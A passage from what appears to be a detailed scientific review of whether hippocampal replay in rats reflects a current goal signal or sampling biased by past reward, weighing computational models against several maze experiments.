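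In this model, repeating a route strengthens its links, so replayed sequences become longer. But at the start of each replay, the model suppresses items in proportion to their activity during the preceding run. A well-practised route is therefore replayed less often, which allows other memories to be replayed.

The context model and the gain-and-need theory make different predictions for a track on which the animal has no choices. A larger reward there cannot improve its decisions, so the gain term predicts no additional replay. The context model predicts more replay because the larger reward is more salient. It also predicts that a striking event without any reward should increase replay, which would not be expected if replay signaled the animal's current target.

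### Reward or surprise

Large rewards are often surprising, so an apparent effect of reward on replay may really be an effect of reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025) designed a task to separate the two. Six rats chose among three arms of a maze, which gave sugar water on 75, 50 or 25 per cent of valid visits. The reward was the same on every arm, but it was most surprising on the arm that gave it least often. Later, the researchers raised the probability of reward on the best arm and lowered it on the worst, then swapped the two.

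Researchers fitted rats' choices with a standard learning model that updates the value of each choice after its outcome, then added simulated replay between the daily sessions. Replaying the choices with the largest recent errors improved the model's predictions, even with only one replayed choice between sessions. Random replay and replay in proportion to expected reward did not. The error-based version had more adjustable parameters, which can improve a fit by themselves, but it gave no improvement when the researchers shuffled the order of the trials.

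This evidence is behavioural. Roscow and colleagues also recorded neural activity in three other rats, from CA1 and the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward learning. They looked at pairs of cells that became active together again during rest after the task. Pairs within the striatum had been more active after a less expected reward, which fits selection by prediction error. But pairs with one cell in CA1 and one in the striatum had been most active as the rat approached an arm where reward was likely. The hippocampal part of the result therefore reflects expected reward, not prediction error. The analysis did not decode paths, so it cannot show where replay ended.

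In the open field, replay favoured HOME, whereas selection by surprise alone would have favoured the RANDOM wells. Once the rat has learned where HOME is, milk at an unpredictable RANDOM well should cause the larger prediction error. Surprise may govern learning between sessions while awake replay follows a different rule.

Roscow and colleagues also reconsider an earlier experiment in which the reward at one end of a track changed. When the reward grew, replay associated with that end increased, which either reward or surprise could explain. When the reward disappeared, replay decreased, although the missing reward must have been surprising. When the reward came back, there was more replay at that end than at the other, although the two rewards were now equal. If outcomes that are better than expected increase replay, that would explain all three results. Gain could explain why worse outcomes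 don't have the same effect, because learning that a reward has gone is of little use to an animal with no better option.

*Post-learning Hippocampal Replay Selectively Reinforces Spatial Memory for Highly Rewarded Locations* (2019) examined reward size in a task the animals knew very well. Large rewards improved memory only in the harder versions of the task, and this benefit depended on ripples after learning. The proportion of replay events rose with reward size and difficulty. SFMA can explain the effect of reward size, but it has no term for difficulty. Selection by usefulness could explain both effects if harder versions leave more room for improvement. However, large rewards can also produce larger positive prediction errors, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reward itself.

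The rule for selecting memories may also change from moment to moment. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that, before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After the outcome, replay favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past. Both patterns would be hard to explain by familiarity, reward or usefulness alone.

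### Shortcuts and the side not taken

Replay of paths that an animal has never run is a good test of whether familiarity is enough to explain which paths are replayed. *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* describes an experiment in which rats ran left loops, right loops or alternating loops of a maze in separate blocks. Replay included a shortcut from the left arm to the right that the rats had never run, and the paper reports that the replayed paths matched neither the most recent experience nor the total amount of experience.

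SFMA can produce the shortcuts because it stores individual steps rather than whole routes. A replay that reaches the junction from one side can continue into the other side if the steps there are close and strong enough. This happened only in the default mode, and it was less frequent when Diekmann and colleagues made the choice of steps less random or when the central corridor had become more familiar than the side arms.

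In the context model, the junction belongs to both loops, so replaying it brings back a context that they share, and the replay can then cross from one loop to the other. Shortcuts made up only about half a per cent of the model's replays, but they show that memories of separate runs can combine into a new path without a goal signal.

The rats also replayed the opposite loop more often when they had been running on only one side than when they had been alternating, which is the reverse of what familiarity alone would predict. The context model can explain this because it suppresses recently active items. SFMA has no comparable term, and Diekmann and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain why replay sometimes favours places the animal has not visited recently.

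### An arm that rats had only seen

In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) tested a path that rats could not have learned by running. Four rats ran along the stem of a T-shaped track while a transparent barrier kept them out of both arms. The experimenters then put food in one arm, in view of the rats, and recorded place cells during a rest period. Afterwards, the rats ran through both arms, which showed the location of each cell's field and the order in which the cells should fire.

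While the rats rested after seeing the food, 7.4 per cent of candidate events matched the order of cells on the arm with the food, compared with 4.9 per cent expected by chance. For the other arm, the figures were 4.4 and 4.2 per cent. Before the rats had seen the track, neither arm appeared more often than expected by chance. Differences in the number of cells or their firing rates did not explain the preference.

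However, the replayed paths were as likely to represent runs away from the food as runs towards it (7.4 and 7.3 per cent), and they did not concentrate at the food's end of the arm. A signal that steered sequences to the food should have favoured paths that led there. These results fit better with stronger memories of the whole arm.

SFMA can reproduce this result only if we assume that looking at an arm strengthens the memory of steps the animal has never taken. Diekmann and colleagues set this strengthening at about 10 per cent of that from a real run for the arm with the food, and 3.5 per cent for the other arm. They chose these values to bring the simulated share close to the observed 7.37 per cent, so the match is not an independent prediction. The observed figure also includes events that would have matched by chance.

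The rats paid more attention to the arm with the food, but the difference was smaller than the 75 to 25 split assumed in SFMA. They spent about two thirds of their time on the side of the stem nearer the food, and their looking times were split about 57 to 43. SFMA could be tested directly by drawing a rat's attention to an arm with something other than food. If attention is enough for an arm to be replayed, the rat should replay that arm too.

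The other models also have to put the unvisited arms into memory before replay begins. The context model learns both arms as sequences and learns the item at the rewarded end faster. The gain-and-need model starts with every possible step, on the assumption that an animal can infer the layout by looking. These assumptions are plausible for a simple track in full view, but they do not explain how the hippocampus assigns cells to places the rat has not yet entered.

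### New routes and aimless paths

A harder case is an efficient route that the animal has not yet run as a whole. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* simulates such a case with five baited sites. The model replays pieces of earlier routes, favouring those associated with reward, and combines them into a shorter route. It predicts that replay between trials will rarely include pieces of inefficient routes. The simulation shows that replay can anticipate a better route if the selection of pieces depends on reward. The model still needs a way to carry reward information back to the earlier steps.

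After rats had foraged in an open field, their replays resembled random walks, although the rats had not moved that way. The average distance between two replayed positions grows as tᵅ, where t is the time between them and α is 0.5 for a random walk. In the recordings, α ranged from 0.45 to 0.53. In the SFMA model, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 when all experiences were equally strong, and from 0.41 to 0.54 when experiences near the centre were stronger.

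The recorded replays had no preferred direction and began all over the arena, which is evidence against simple copying of past runs. They do not help to choose between a goal signal and biased sampling, because the task had no fixed goal and so there was no reason to expect a goal signal to steer replay.

### Selection after the path has formed

The hippocampus might also generate many paths first and select among them afterwards. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2018) propose in *Remembering rewarding futures* that CA3 produces sequences regardless of their value, including paths the animal has never run, and that CA1 then strengthens those that lead to reward. They cite recordings in which CA1 cells with fields near rewards were especially likely to fire together during ripples, while such cells in CA3 were not. CA1 activity also reflects the expected value of choices more strongly than CA3 activity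 does.

If CA1 strengthens only some of the sequences it receives, its replays could end at the reward even if the rule that generates the paths doesn't favor reward. Jung and colleagues suggest that CA1 selects sequences through learned changes in its connections from CA3. This would still be biased sampling, because the preference would come from past reward. The selection would be a goal signal if activity representing the current target could change it without changing those connections.

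Recording from CA3 and CA1 during the same replays would test the proposal. If it is right, endpoints decoded from CA3 should favour the reward less than those decoded from CA1. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from CA1, so their results cannot show whether the preference for HOME arose there or in its inputs.

### Which results need a goal signal

Models that select stored experiences for replay can explain why sleep replay favours rewarded places, why larger rewards increase reverse replay, and how replay can create shortcuts or include a maze arm the animal has seen but never entered. None of these results requires a goal signal, although each model relies on its own assumptions.

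The models support the endpoint result at HOME less directly. Their reward simulations measure how often replay includes the rewarded place, not how often it ends there, and the relation between the two depends on how replay stops. In the context model, replay is equally likely to stop after each item, apart from stops caused by irrelevant items, so a place that appears twice as often should also be the endpoint about twice as often. But in SFMA's reward simulations, replays always lasted ten steps. A replay that reached the reward after four steps would have to move on, because inhibition prevents it from staying there.

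Replays that end at HOME are still compatible with selection from memory, provided that memories of an old HOME fade overnight. It is harder to explain why replay contained HOME less often when the rat was about to go elsewhere. Experience strength and the speed of learning hardly change from one pause to the next. In models based on selection from memory, either something else would have to influence replay, or the rat's choice would have to follow from whichever path happened to be replayed.

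## What happens when the reward moves or is no longer wanted

A goal signal should follow the animal's current target, while a map biased by past reward should lag behind it. Experimenters can test this by moving the reward or changing what the animal wants.

Changing what the animal wants (revaluation) separates the two readings better than moving the reward does. An animal has to find a moved reward, and each reward it finds at the new site also starts to change the map. Revaluation leaves the reward in place and adds no new experience. Psychologists use related designs to test whether people plan. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018), 24 people learned a series of two choices that led to money, and then only the later stage changed. If they chose differently when they returned to the start, they had probably combined the change with what they already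 knew about the route.

A biased map can update quickly. Neuroscience News' *Brain Maps of Reward Adapt Fast to New Experiences* describes a Stanford study in which maps of reward in the mouse hippocampus updated almost instantly when the reward moved. Replay that promptly follows a moved reward could therefore reflect either a goal or a biased map. Replay that stays with the old reward after the animal has given up on it is more informative, because a signal for the current target could not produce it.

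### Hungry one day and thirsty the next

In *Motivational State Influences the Content of Hippocampal Sequences*, Carey (2015) trained three rats on a T-shaped maze with food pellets at the end of the left arm and sugar water at the end of the right. Carey restricted the rats' food and water on alternate days. When hungry, the rats chose the food arm in 125 of 144 free trials (87 per cent), and when thirsty, they chose the water arm in 112 of 141 (79 per cent). A barrier forced them down the arm they chose less often at least five times per session, so Carey could measure place fields on both sides.

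Matthijs van der Meer's laboratory, where Carey did this work, later added a fourth rat and in 2019 published an analysis of 19 sessions. Replay was biased towards the water side on hungry days and the food side on thirsty days, the opposite of what the rats wanted. This bias was present while the rats rested before the day's first run, and running did not reverse it. The rats switched between hunger and thirst 15 times, and in 13 of these switches pre-task replay shifted in the opposite direction to behaviour. When the group decoded the two arms without the shared stem, the correlation between how much a rat ran to one side and how much it replayed that side was −0.88.

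To account for differences between the two arms, the group decoded each ripple as a single time window and calculated the odds that its spikes represented the left or right side. It repeated the calculation 1,000 times with the left and right firing maps randomly swapped, then measured how far the real odds were from the average of the swapped versions. Having more cells or faster-firing cells for one arm would affect both the real and swapped odds, so it could not create a lean alone. While the rats ran beyond the choice point, the decoder identified the correct side 83 per cent of the time for food and 92 per cent for water. That difference might favour one arm every day, but accuracy was no different between hungry and thirsty days, so it cannot explain a lean that changed with whether the rats were hungry or thirsty.

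A separate analysis found 3,780 ordered sequences, and the bias was in the same direction in all four rats. But one rat supplied more than half of these sequences, and another only 95. When the researchers counted only the sequences beyond the choice point, the direction was the same but the difference was not significant (P = 0.29). The experiment is therefore better evidence about which side of the maze replay represents than about where the replayed paths end.

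### An earlier result that pointed the other way

Carey had reached the opposite conclusion using data from the first three rats, in which replay before the task seemed to favour the wanted reward. For pairs of cells with fields on the same arm, Carey measured how much more often the two cells fired together in candidate replay events than their separate activity would predict. On hungry days, the average score was 0.75 for pairs on the food arm and 0.44 for pairs on the water arm. On thirsty days, it was 0.68 for food-arm pairs and 0.95 for water-arm pairs.

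The two results may be compatible, because a pair score measures how well two cells are coordinated, not how often their arm is replayed. Suppose each cell fires in half of the replays of its arm and is otherwise silent. If 20 of 100 events cover the arm, the expected score for a pair is about 4.4. If 40 events cover it, the expected score falls to about 3.7, because more active cells fire together more often by chance. The less replayed arm can therefore have the higher score, although enough firing outside those replays would reverse this.

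The activity of single cells measures frequency more directly, and in two of the three rats it agrees with the later result. In one of these two, cells that fire on the food arm took part in 10 per cent of events on hungry days and 19 per cent on thirsty days, while cells that fire on the water arm took part in 18 per cent and 11 per cent. The third rat showed the reverse, and the overall effect was not significant. Carey also found too few ordered sequences in two of the rats to compare the arms. The 2019 analysis deserves more weight, but the disagreement shows that the answer can depend heavily on the measure.

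### Why replay might favour the unwanted side

Replay did not favour food when the rats were hungry, as it should have if a signal steered it towards the current target. Its bias also differed between days, whereas a map that never changed should have kept it the same. Hunger and thirst, or something that alternated with them, must therefore have influenced replay.

One possible explanation for the bias is the previous day's running. Because the restriction alternated daily, the arm that a rat wanted today was the one it had mostly neglected yesterday. A slowly changing map would still be biased towards yesterday's target in the morning, and so would replay. But the map should then have shifted towards today's target as the rat collected rewards there, and replay showed no such shift. A stronger preference on one day should also have produced a stronger replay bias the next morning, but van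 der Meer's group found no such relation. They compared the strength of the preference regardless of which arm the rat preferred, because the daily alternation alone would otherwise have created a correlation.

The group found that the bias in replay predicted how strong the rat's preference was on the same day. They took this as support for the view that motivational state directly influences replay, so that a hungrier rat both chooses food more and replays the water side more. This is the best-supported explanation, but it rests on 19 sessions and doesn't account for why the brain would work this way. Replay might protect the memory of the neglected option, or it might bring up an option for the rat to reject.

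Hunger and thirst here seem to act as a signal that changes replay while the spatial map stays readable, which meets part of the definition of a goal signal. But the signal would have to push replay away from the target, which could still be useful to the animal but cannot explain why replay in the open field ended at HOME.

Replay from the rest period before the task is harder to interpret because, on the first trial, Carey's rats chose the reward they lacked on 56 per cent of hungry days and 44 per cent of thirsty days, no better than chance. They may have wanted water without remembering which arm led to it, and a goal signal for that arm would require both. This problem doesn't apply to the pauses later in the session, when the rats were choosing well and replay still favoured the arm they weren't choosing.

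### A goal that moved within the session

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, moved the reward instead. Four rats ran an eight-arm maze in which only one arm gave a large reward at any time. Each trial began with a small reward at a home port in the central box. The rat then had to hold its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds before it could choose an arm. It searched until it found the goal arm, then kept returning until it had been rewarded there between 4 and 15 times. The goal then moved without warning to an arm that had not yet been the goal that session.

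The enforced waits left plenty of time for replay before each choice. Gillespie and colleagues decoded it with a state-space model, which estimates a hidden position from the spikes and an assumption about how that position moves. Their model updated the position every 2 milliseconds and allowed two kinds of movement. In one, the position stayed where it was or moved to a neighbouring 5 cm section. In the other, it could jump anywhere on the maze. The model used all spikes above a voltage threshold, including those the researchers could not assign to a particular cell.

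About 95 per cent of ripples fitted continuous movement. Gillespie and colleagues called an event remote if most of its decoded probability lay in a different part of the maze from the rat. They therefore measured which arm an event represented, not where it ended. About 80 per cent of events began near the rat and moved away, so many events that represented an arm probably also ended there.

While the rats were searching, about 20 per cent of the remote events before a choice represented the goal of the previous block, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from an even spread over eight arms. The arm the rat had just visited appeared less often than chance, and in two of the rats the arm it was about to visit appeared slightly more often than chance.

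To separate these influences, Gillespie and colleagues fitted a model of the form

log(expected replays of an arm) = β₀ + β₁ × future + β₂ × past + β₃ × former goal.

Each term after β₀ is 1 if the arm belongs to that category on that trial and 0 if it doesn't. For trials after the rat had found the goal, they added a term for the current goal. Each category multiplies the replay rate by the exponential of its coefficient. Being the former goal roughly doubled the rate, the strongest and most consistent effect across the four rats. If one arm out of eight had twice the rate of each of the others, it would get 2/9, or 22 per cent, of the events, which agrees well with the direct count.

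The rats still replayed the former goal most often after they had found the new one and were returning to it reliably. Replay of the current goal increased consistently only after the rats had been rewarded there at least five times. Replay of a goal was most frequent several trials after its last reward and remained high for at least two more blocks. The rats' visits to that arm fell to the ordinary level within a few trials, so replay lagged behind behavior, as biased sampling predicts.

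For each rat, Gillespie and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in replay could be explained by the number of rewards the rat had received at the current goal, and by how long ago it had visited an arm that had not provided a reward in that session.

| Rat | Ripples with remote content | Variation in replay of the current goal explained by its rewards | Variation in replay of unrewarded arms explained by time since the last visit |
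|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 47.2% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

All eight relations were statistically significant, and replay increased with both reward and time since the last visit. But these relations explain very little of what the rat replayed on a given trial. Even the former goal accounted for only about a fifth of remote events, and most of the rest represented arms with no special status.

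Gillespie and colleagues found that rats were as likely to visit the former goal after replaying it as any other arm. They therefore found no sign that this replay warns the rat away from the old goal, as it might if replay were a goal signal.

### Could a goal signal have been hidden?

On this maze, the arm the rat wants is usually the one it has just left. Suppose a history of reward doubles an arm's replay rate and a very recent visit halves it. While the rat keeps returning to the goal arm, the two effects cancel and the arm is replayed at the baseline rate. When the rat stops going there, the halving ends and the arm's replay rate doubles, even though the arm no longer gives a reward. This could explain why replay of a goal peaked only after the rewards had ended.

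A modest goal signal could be hidden in the same way. If it raised replay of the current goal arm to 1.5 times the ordinary rate, that would still be below the former goal's twofold increase. The model can estimate separate effects for the current goal and the last arm visited because the rats made errors on 23 to 39 per cent of the trials after they had found the goal, so the last arm visited was not always the goal. But after a single error, the rat had usually been at the goal two trials earlier, and replay of arms visited that recently was also reduced. The results rule out a goal signal strong enough to dominate replay, but not a weak one.

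### Whether the moving goal distorted the map

If repeated rewards had changed the place fields on the goal arm, the decoder might have assigned replay events to the wrong arm. Gillespie and colleagues checked this by decoding the rats' position as they ran. The median error was less than one 5 cm section, and the error on the goal arm did not change systematically over a block. So the lasting preference for former goals is unlikely to come from a large change in where cells fired.

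This does not rule out the other forms of biased sampling. Stronger links towards the old goal, or stronger memories of it, would not affect how well a running rat's position can be decoded from its spikes. In the model from Diekmann and colleagues, for example, experience strength would keep favouring an old goal without any change in the place fields. Even a moderate number of extra cells on the goal arm might go unnoticed, since the error was already smaller than the sections the decoder could distinguish.

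### Correct trials and errors

Sometimes the target stays in the same place but the animal fails to go there. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* tested four rats on a circular track with a different reward location each day. In each of eight trials, a visible marker first showed the rat where to stop for a reward. After 30 seconds in a rest box, the rat had to stop at the same place without the marker.

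In the rest box, replays came to end disproportionately at the reward location on correct trials but not on error trials. The decoded sequences were equally clear on both kinds of trial, so replay had not generally broken down on error trials.

A fixed bias in the map could not produce a real difference of this kind, since the same map would be present on every trial, but a bias that was still forming could. The preference for the reward location developed over the session, and rats learned the location during the first few trials. If errors were more common early on, the error trials would include more replay from before the map became biased. Gillespie and colleagues raise this objection to another maze experiment, in which errors occurred mainly while the rats were learning that day's reward locations.

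Another possibility is that the rats learned poorly on particular trials. Theta sweeps covered shorter distances on trials that ended in an error, even while the marker was visible and every rat stopped in the right place, so the difference arose before the rat had to remember anything. If shorter sweeps strengthened the links between places less, that could impair both the memory and the later replay without any goal signal.

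The rats' errors also fit poorly with the idea that replay shows a goal. If a rat stopped at the wrong place because it had the wrong target, replay should have ended at that place too. But agreement between where replay ended and where the rat stopped was only 0.07 in the first four trials and 0.04 in the last four, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most errors were only one stopping place away from the reward, though, so a small difference in targets would be hard to detect.

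It is also uncertain whether correct and error trials really differed. The experimenters compared each group with its own chance level, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the two groups differ. There also seem to be fewer data from error trials, since correct tests contained 1,879 forward-going sweeps and error tests 959. If correct trials had an excess of endpoints 2.5 standard errors above chance, the same excess in half as many events would be only 1.8 standard errors above chance, below the usual threshold of about 2.

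After a further five-minute break, the bias was gone, but the rats still found the reward location more often than expected by chance. This result is more informative, because the rats evidently had a target that replay did not reflect. The paper suggests that the cortex may have stored the location by then, so that the hippocampus was no longer needed.

### Whether the tasks explain the disagreement

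A defender of the goal signal can reply that it may direct replay only when the animal has to work out a new path. The rat often had to do this to reach HOME in the open field, but not on these mazes. On the eight-arm maze, the rat always chose from the same central box and a single corridor led to each goal, so it only had to remember which arm to enter. Gillespie and colleagues used two central ports so that the rats could not rely on a fixed series of movements, but the ports were just 7.5 cm apart.

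The T-maze had only two paths, which never changed during the experiment. Replay could help even less with the choice there, so its bias towards the unwanted side might reflect how the brain maintains memories when the route is easy. The circular track is harder to classify because its goal changed daily, as in the open field, but the rats always ran round it in the same direction.

Gillespie and colleagues attribute the replay of future paths in other tasks to the many past rewards at the rat's destination. Past rewards could also explain replay in the experiment with changing barriers. According to *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, a typical session had about 40 trials to the Home well and 40 to randomly chosen other wells. There were eight other wells, so rats were rewarded at Home about eight times as often as at any one of them.

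The timing gives this explanation some support. On the eight-arm maze, replay of the current goal increased reliably after five rewards, and HOME had delivered about seven rewards by the time smooth paths to it appeared.

Reward history could also produce an effect of roughly the right size. If ten rewards double an arm's replay rate, each reward adds about a tenth of the ordinary rate. Suppose rewards added weight to wells in the open field in the same way. After ten trials, HOME would have 11 rewards and a weight of 2.1, while the other wells would have weights of 1.1 or 1. HOME would receive 5.5 per cent of the endpoints, about twice an average well's share. After 19 trials, it would receive 7.5 per cent, or 2.7 times the average. The published statistics require a ratio of at least 1.7, so an effect of reward history as strong as that seen on the eight-arm maze might be enough to make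 HOME stand out.

But the effect of recent visits on replay is a problem for this account. On the eight-arm maze, replay avoided the arm that the rat had just left. In the open field, a rat drinking at a RANDOM well had been at HOME only one search earlier, yet replay favoured HOME. Neuronal fatigue could explain both results if it suppresses only replay of the path just run, because a replay into the arm just left would follow the same corridor that the rat used to leave it. Otherwise, something, possibly a goal signal, must have drawn replay to HOME strongly enough to overcome the avoidance.

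The idea that replay avoids recently visited places also fails to explain the whole T-maze result. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that hungry rats replayed the water side because it had reliably given reward and they had not been there lately. This explains replay during and after the day's running, but not before it. At that point the rats had gone longest without visiting the side they now wanted, yet replay favoured the other side. Replay of former goals fits this earlier period better, since the previous day's goal was the side they no longer wanted. But if that were the explanation, the previous day's preference should have predicted the size of the bias, and it did not.

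Memories of former goals must also fade at different speeds. On the eight-arm maze, the preference for an old goal outlasted two further blocks, which probably took half an hour or more. On the circular track it had gone after five minutes, and in the open field it had gone by the next day. Training may account for some of the difference, because rats that have learned yesterday's goal never returns have little reason to keep replaying it.

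The rat's location during replay may also matter. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, experimenters changed the amount of reward on one side of a T-maze after rats had formed a lasting preference. During one period of memory updating, replay that occurred while the rats drank at the start of the maze predicted their choices better than before, but awake replay in a separate rest box did not change. Replay that starts at the reward can adjust within a session, as Kleinman and Foster found for reverse replay.

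Moving HOME halfway through an open-field session would show whether the tasks differ. If reward history drives replay in both, replayed paths should keep ending at the old HOME for many trials after the rat has stopped returning there, and should end at the new HOME as often only after several rewards there. If the open field engages a goal signal, replay endpoints should move to the new HOME within a trial or two of the rat's first direct run to it. On the ten-well track, sequences did shift towards a new well within a block.

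## A goal signal separate from the spatial map

Golipour and colleagues found the shift on the ten-well track in the most direct search so far for a goal signal. They recorded 1,861 CA1 neurons in nine rats. They also recorded from two regions that might send the hippocampus information about the goal, and silenced one of those regions.

In each trial, the rat ran from one end of the 2-metre track to the middle goal, on to the far end, back to the middle goal and back to the start. The middle goal was always one of wells 4 to 7, and it was the same in blocks 1 and 3 but different in block 2. In the first trial of a new block, lights came on under all ten wells and water was already at the new goal. After that, the rat had to lick the correct well for about a second before water came. The rats were correct 86 per cent of the time.

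Bringing back the old goal in block 3 makes it possible to separate the effect of the goal from slow drift in the recordings. Drift should make blocks 1 and 3 the least alike, because they are furthest apart in time. Instead, the firing patterns of place cells were more strongly correlated between blocks 1 and 3 (0.77) than between blocks 1 and 2 (0.61). The same was true of cells without clear spatial tuning (0.34 and 0.23).

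### An axis for the goal

To find out whether the changes in firing rate that accompanied a new goal could carry information about it without disturbing the information about position, Golipour and colleagues used demixed principal component analysis. It starts by splitting the average firing rate of cell i, at place x in block b, into parts:

rᵢ(x, b) = mᵢ + sᵢ(x) + gᵢ(b) + cᵢ(x, b).

Here mᵢ is the cell's overall average, sᵢ depends only on place, gᵢ depends only on the block, and cᵢ covers any effect of the block that varies with place. We can treat the activity of 200 cells at one moment as a point in a 200-dimensional space. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which this point moves most, whatever causes the movement. The demixed version finds some directions that best recover the place part and others that best recover the block part.

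Suppose cell A fires at 12 spikes per second at one place and 4 at another, and cell B does the opposite. In block 2, each cell fires 2 spikes per second faster at both places than in block 1. A's rate minus B's is 8 at the first place and −8 at the second in both blocks, so it identifies the place. The sum of their rates is 16 in block 1 and 20 in block 2 at both places, so it identifies the block. The sum and difference correspond to perpendicular axes, so activity can change along one without changing along the other.

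In the recordings, the main block axis accounted for 4.9 per cent of the variation in CA1 activity, and the two main position axes for 40.1 per cent. The block axis was nearly at right angles to the position axes. A classifier could identify the goal configuration from activity along the block axis, but did little better than chance using activity along the position axes.

The right angle is not very surprising, because two random directions in a space with 200 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular. The analysis also chose the axis by contrasting pooled blocks 1 and 3 with block 2, so some separation along it is unavoidable. As a control, Golipour and colleagues cut single blocks into three parts and labelled the middle part as if it had a different goal. Real changes of goal were easier to detect than these false ones. But parts of one block are closer together in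 time than whole blocks are, so the control may underestimate the effect of drift. The higher correlation between blocks 1 and 3 is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on choosing an axis.

### A signal that lasts through pauses

A goal signal could steer replay only if it were present while the rat was still. Golipour and colleagues looked for such a signal in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behaviour, and in the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus. They recorded 708 prefrontal neurons from three rats and 503 reuniens neurons from three rats.

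They trained a classifier on two-second stretches of activity from the whole session, regardless of where the rat was or whether it was moving. It identified the current goal configuration 75 per cent of the time from each of the other two regions and 71 per cent from CA1; chance was 50 per cent. It worked about as well while the rat stood licking as while it ran. After the goal changed, activity in all three regions switched within one or two trials.

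The prefrontal cortex and nucleus reuniens carried much less information about the rat's position than CA1 did. Decoding position from them gave errors of about 40 cm, compared with about 13 cm from CA1. They are therefore plausible sources of a goal signal separate from the spatial map.

### Sequences before the rat sets off

Golipour and colleagues then decoded CA1 activity from the three seconds before each journey. An event counted as a sequence if it lasted more than 20 milliseconds, moved in steps of less than 20 cm and reached a point at least 25 cm from the rat. These criteria are looser than those for the open-field trajectories. The events lasted about 50 milliseconds on average.

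The shift towards the new middle well and back occurred whether a session's new goal was further along the track or nearer, so sequences becoming generally longer or shorter cannot explain it. But the measure was how long decoded positions stayed near a well, not how many sequences ended there.

The classifier also identified the goal configuration from single sequences 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3 per cent in the control that divided single blocks. That is about one more correct answer in every 20 sequences.

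Even this small difference may not reflect a separate goal signal. The classifier's training data included the time the rat spent drinking. In block 2, the rat drinks at the new middle well, so cells with fields there are active for longer, and the classifier can use their spikes as evidence for block 2. A sequence that runs to the new well activates the same cells, so the classifier could label it correctly just because of where it went. Comparing sequences that cover the same stretch of track in both blocks would avoid this problem.

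### Silencing the nucleus reuniens

To test whether CA1 depends on the reuniens for this signal, Golipour and colleagues used a virus to give reuniens neurons a light-sensitive protein that suppresses their firing. In four rats, they delivered a quarter-second pulse of light every five seconds throughout the session. They compared 10 sessions with light to 14 without it.

| Measure | Without light | With light |
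|---|---|---|
| Place cells that changed their rate with the goal | 39.1% | 29.6% |
| Goal configuration identified from two-second stretches of CA1 activity | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| Goal configuration identified from single sequences (control level) | 60.8% (55.2%) | 58.4% (55.9%) |
| Error in decoded position | 10.9 cm | 11.9 cm |
| Correct choices by the rats | 89.5% | 86.5% |

The changes in the first two rows were statistically significant, but the changes in position decoding and the rats' choices were not. Silencing removed about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing, so either the suppression was incomplete or some of the goal information reached CA1 by another route. Sequences were as frequent and as long as before, but they spent less time near the middle goal relative to the stretch before it (P = 0.038). With the light on, the sequences also no longer shifted significantly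 between blocks.

This is the best causal evidence that a signal from outside the hippocampus affects where its sequences go while the map stays largely intact, but the effect on the sequences is close to the threshold for significance and comes from four rats. For single sequences, the classifier performed above its control level only without light. That does not establish that the two conditions differ, especially since the light condition had fewer sessions. The experiments with light also began after about three weeks of recording without it. If most of the sessions without light came from those earlier weeks, extra practice could account for some of the difference.

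The lack of an effect on behaviour is hard to interpret, because rats with hippocampal lesions can still learn and perform tasks on this maze. The rats probably didn't need the CA1 signal here. Golipour and colleagues propose that the signal helps to plan or simulate journeys in more complex spaces, but their task doesn't test this.

Silencing also had no significant effect on sequences before runs to the ends of the track. Those sequences are normally modestly biased towards the end the rat is about to visit. The track ends were rewarded in every block, so a signal that distinguishes the blocks gives no information about the ends. Something else must produce the bias, and stronger links towards the two permanently rewarded wells would be enough.

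### A goal or a label for the block

Golipour and colleagues use "goal state" to mean the set of wells that are rewarded in a block, not the rat's next destination. At the start of a journey, they could decode the next destination from prefrontal cortex or reuniens activity no better than chance. So the goal-state signal can change while the spatial map stays the same, and it seems to influence sequences, but it does not by itself specify the current target.

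Suppose one block rewards wells 1, 4 and 10 and the next rewards wells 1, 7 and 10. A rat at well 1 is about to run to well 4 in the first block and to well 7 in the second. At well 4 in the first block, it may be about to run to well 10 or back to well 1, depending on where it came from, but the block signal is the same either way. The signal could identify the target only in combination with the rat's position and its place in the cycle of journeys.

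A context label would be enough to explain why the sequences shift if the hippocampus kept a separate set of biased links for each configuration. One set would favour paths to well 4, and the other would favour paths to well 7. When the label changed, CA1 would sample from the other set, and the sequences would move to the new well without relearning. Golipour and colleagues interpret their results in a similar way. They describe parallel maps that share a spatial layout and a signal that selects between them.

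On this view, each map could still produce replay by biased sampling. Unlike with an ordinary biased map, an animal can return to a familiar configuration at once instead of relearning it. A well that had never been a goal would not yet have a map, so sequences should reach it only after some learning. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities, because the rats had practised with changing middle wells before the recordings and only four wells could be the middle goal.

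### A signal for the next destination

Another part of the rat brain, the orbitofrontal cortex, carries a signal for the next destination. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) recorded from this region, on the underside of the frontal lobe, while four rats ran between pairs of wells on a similar ten-well track (*The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*). After a rat made at least six correct choices in a row, a new pair of wells began to give water.

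Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex represented the well where the rat stood until shortly before it set off. The next well became detectable 1.1 seconds before the rat moved, and the activity continued to represent that well throughout the journey. The activity switched abruptly from one well to the next, without passing through the positions between them as a place-cell sequence would. When the rat was about to go to the wrong well, activity at the start of the journey indicated that well as accurately as it indicated the right well on correct trials, which a record of past reward alone would not explain.

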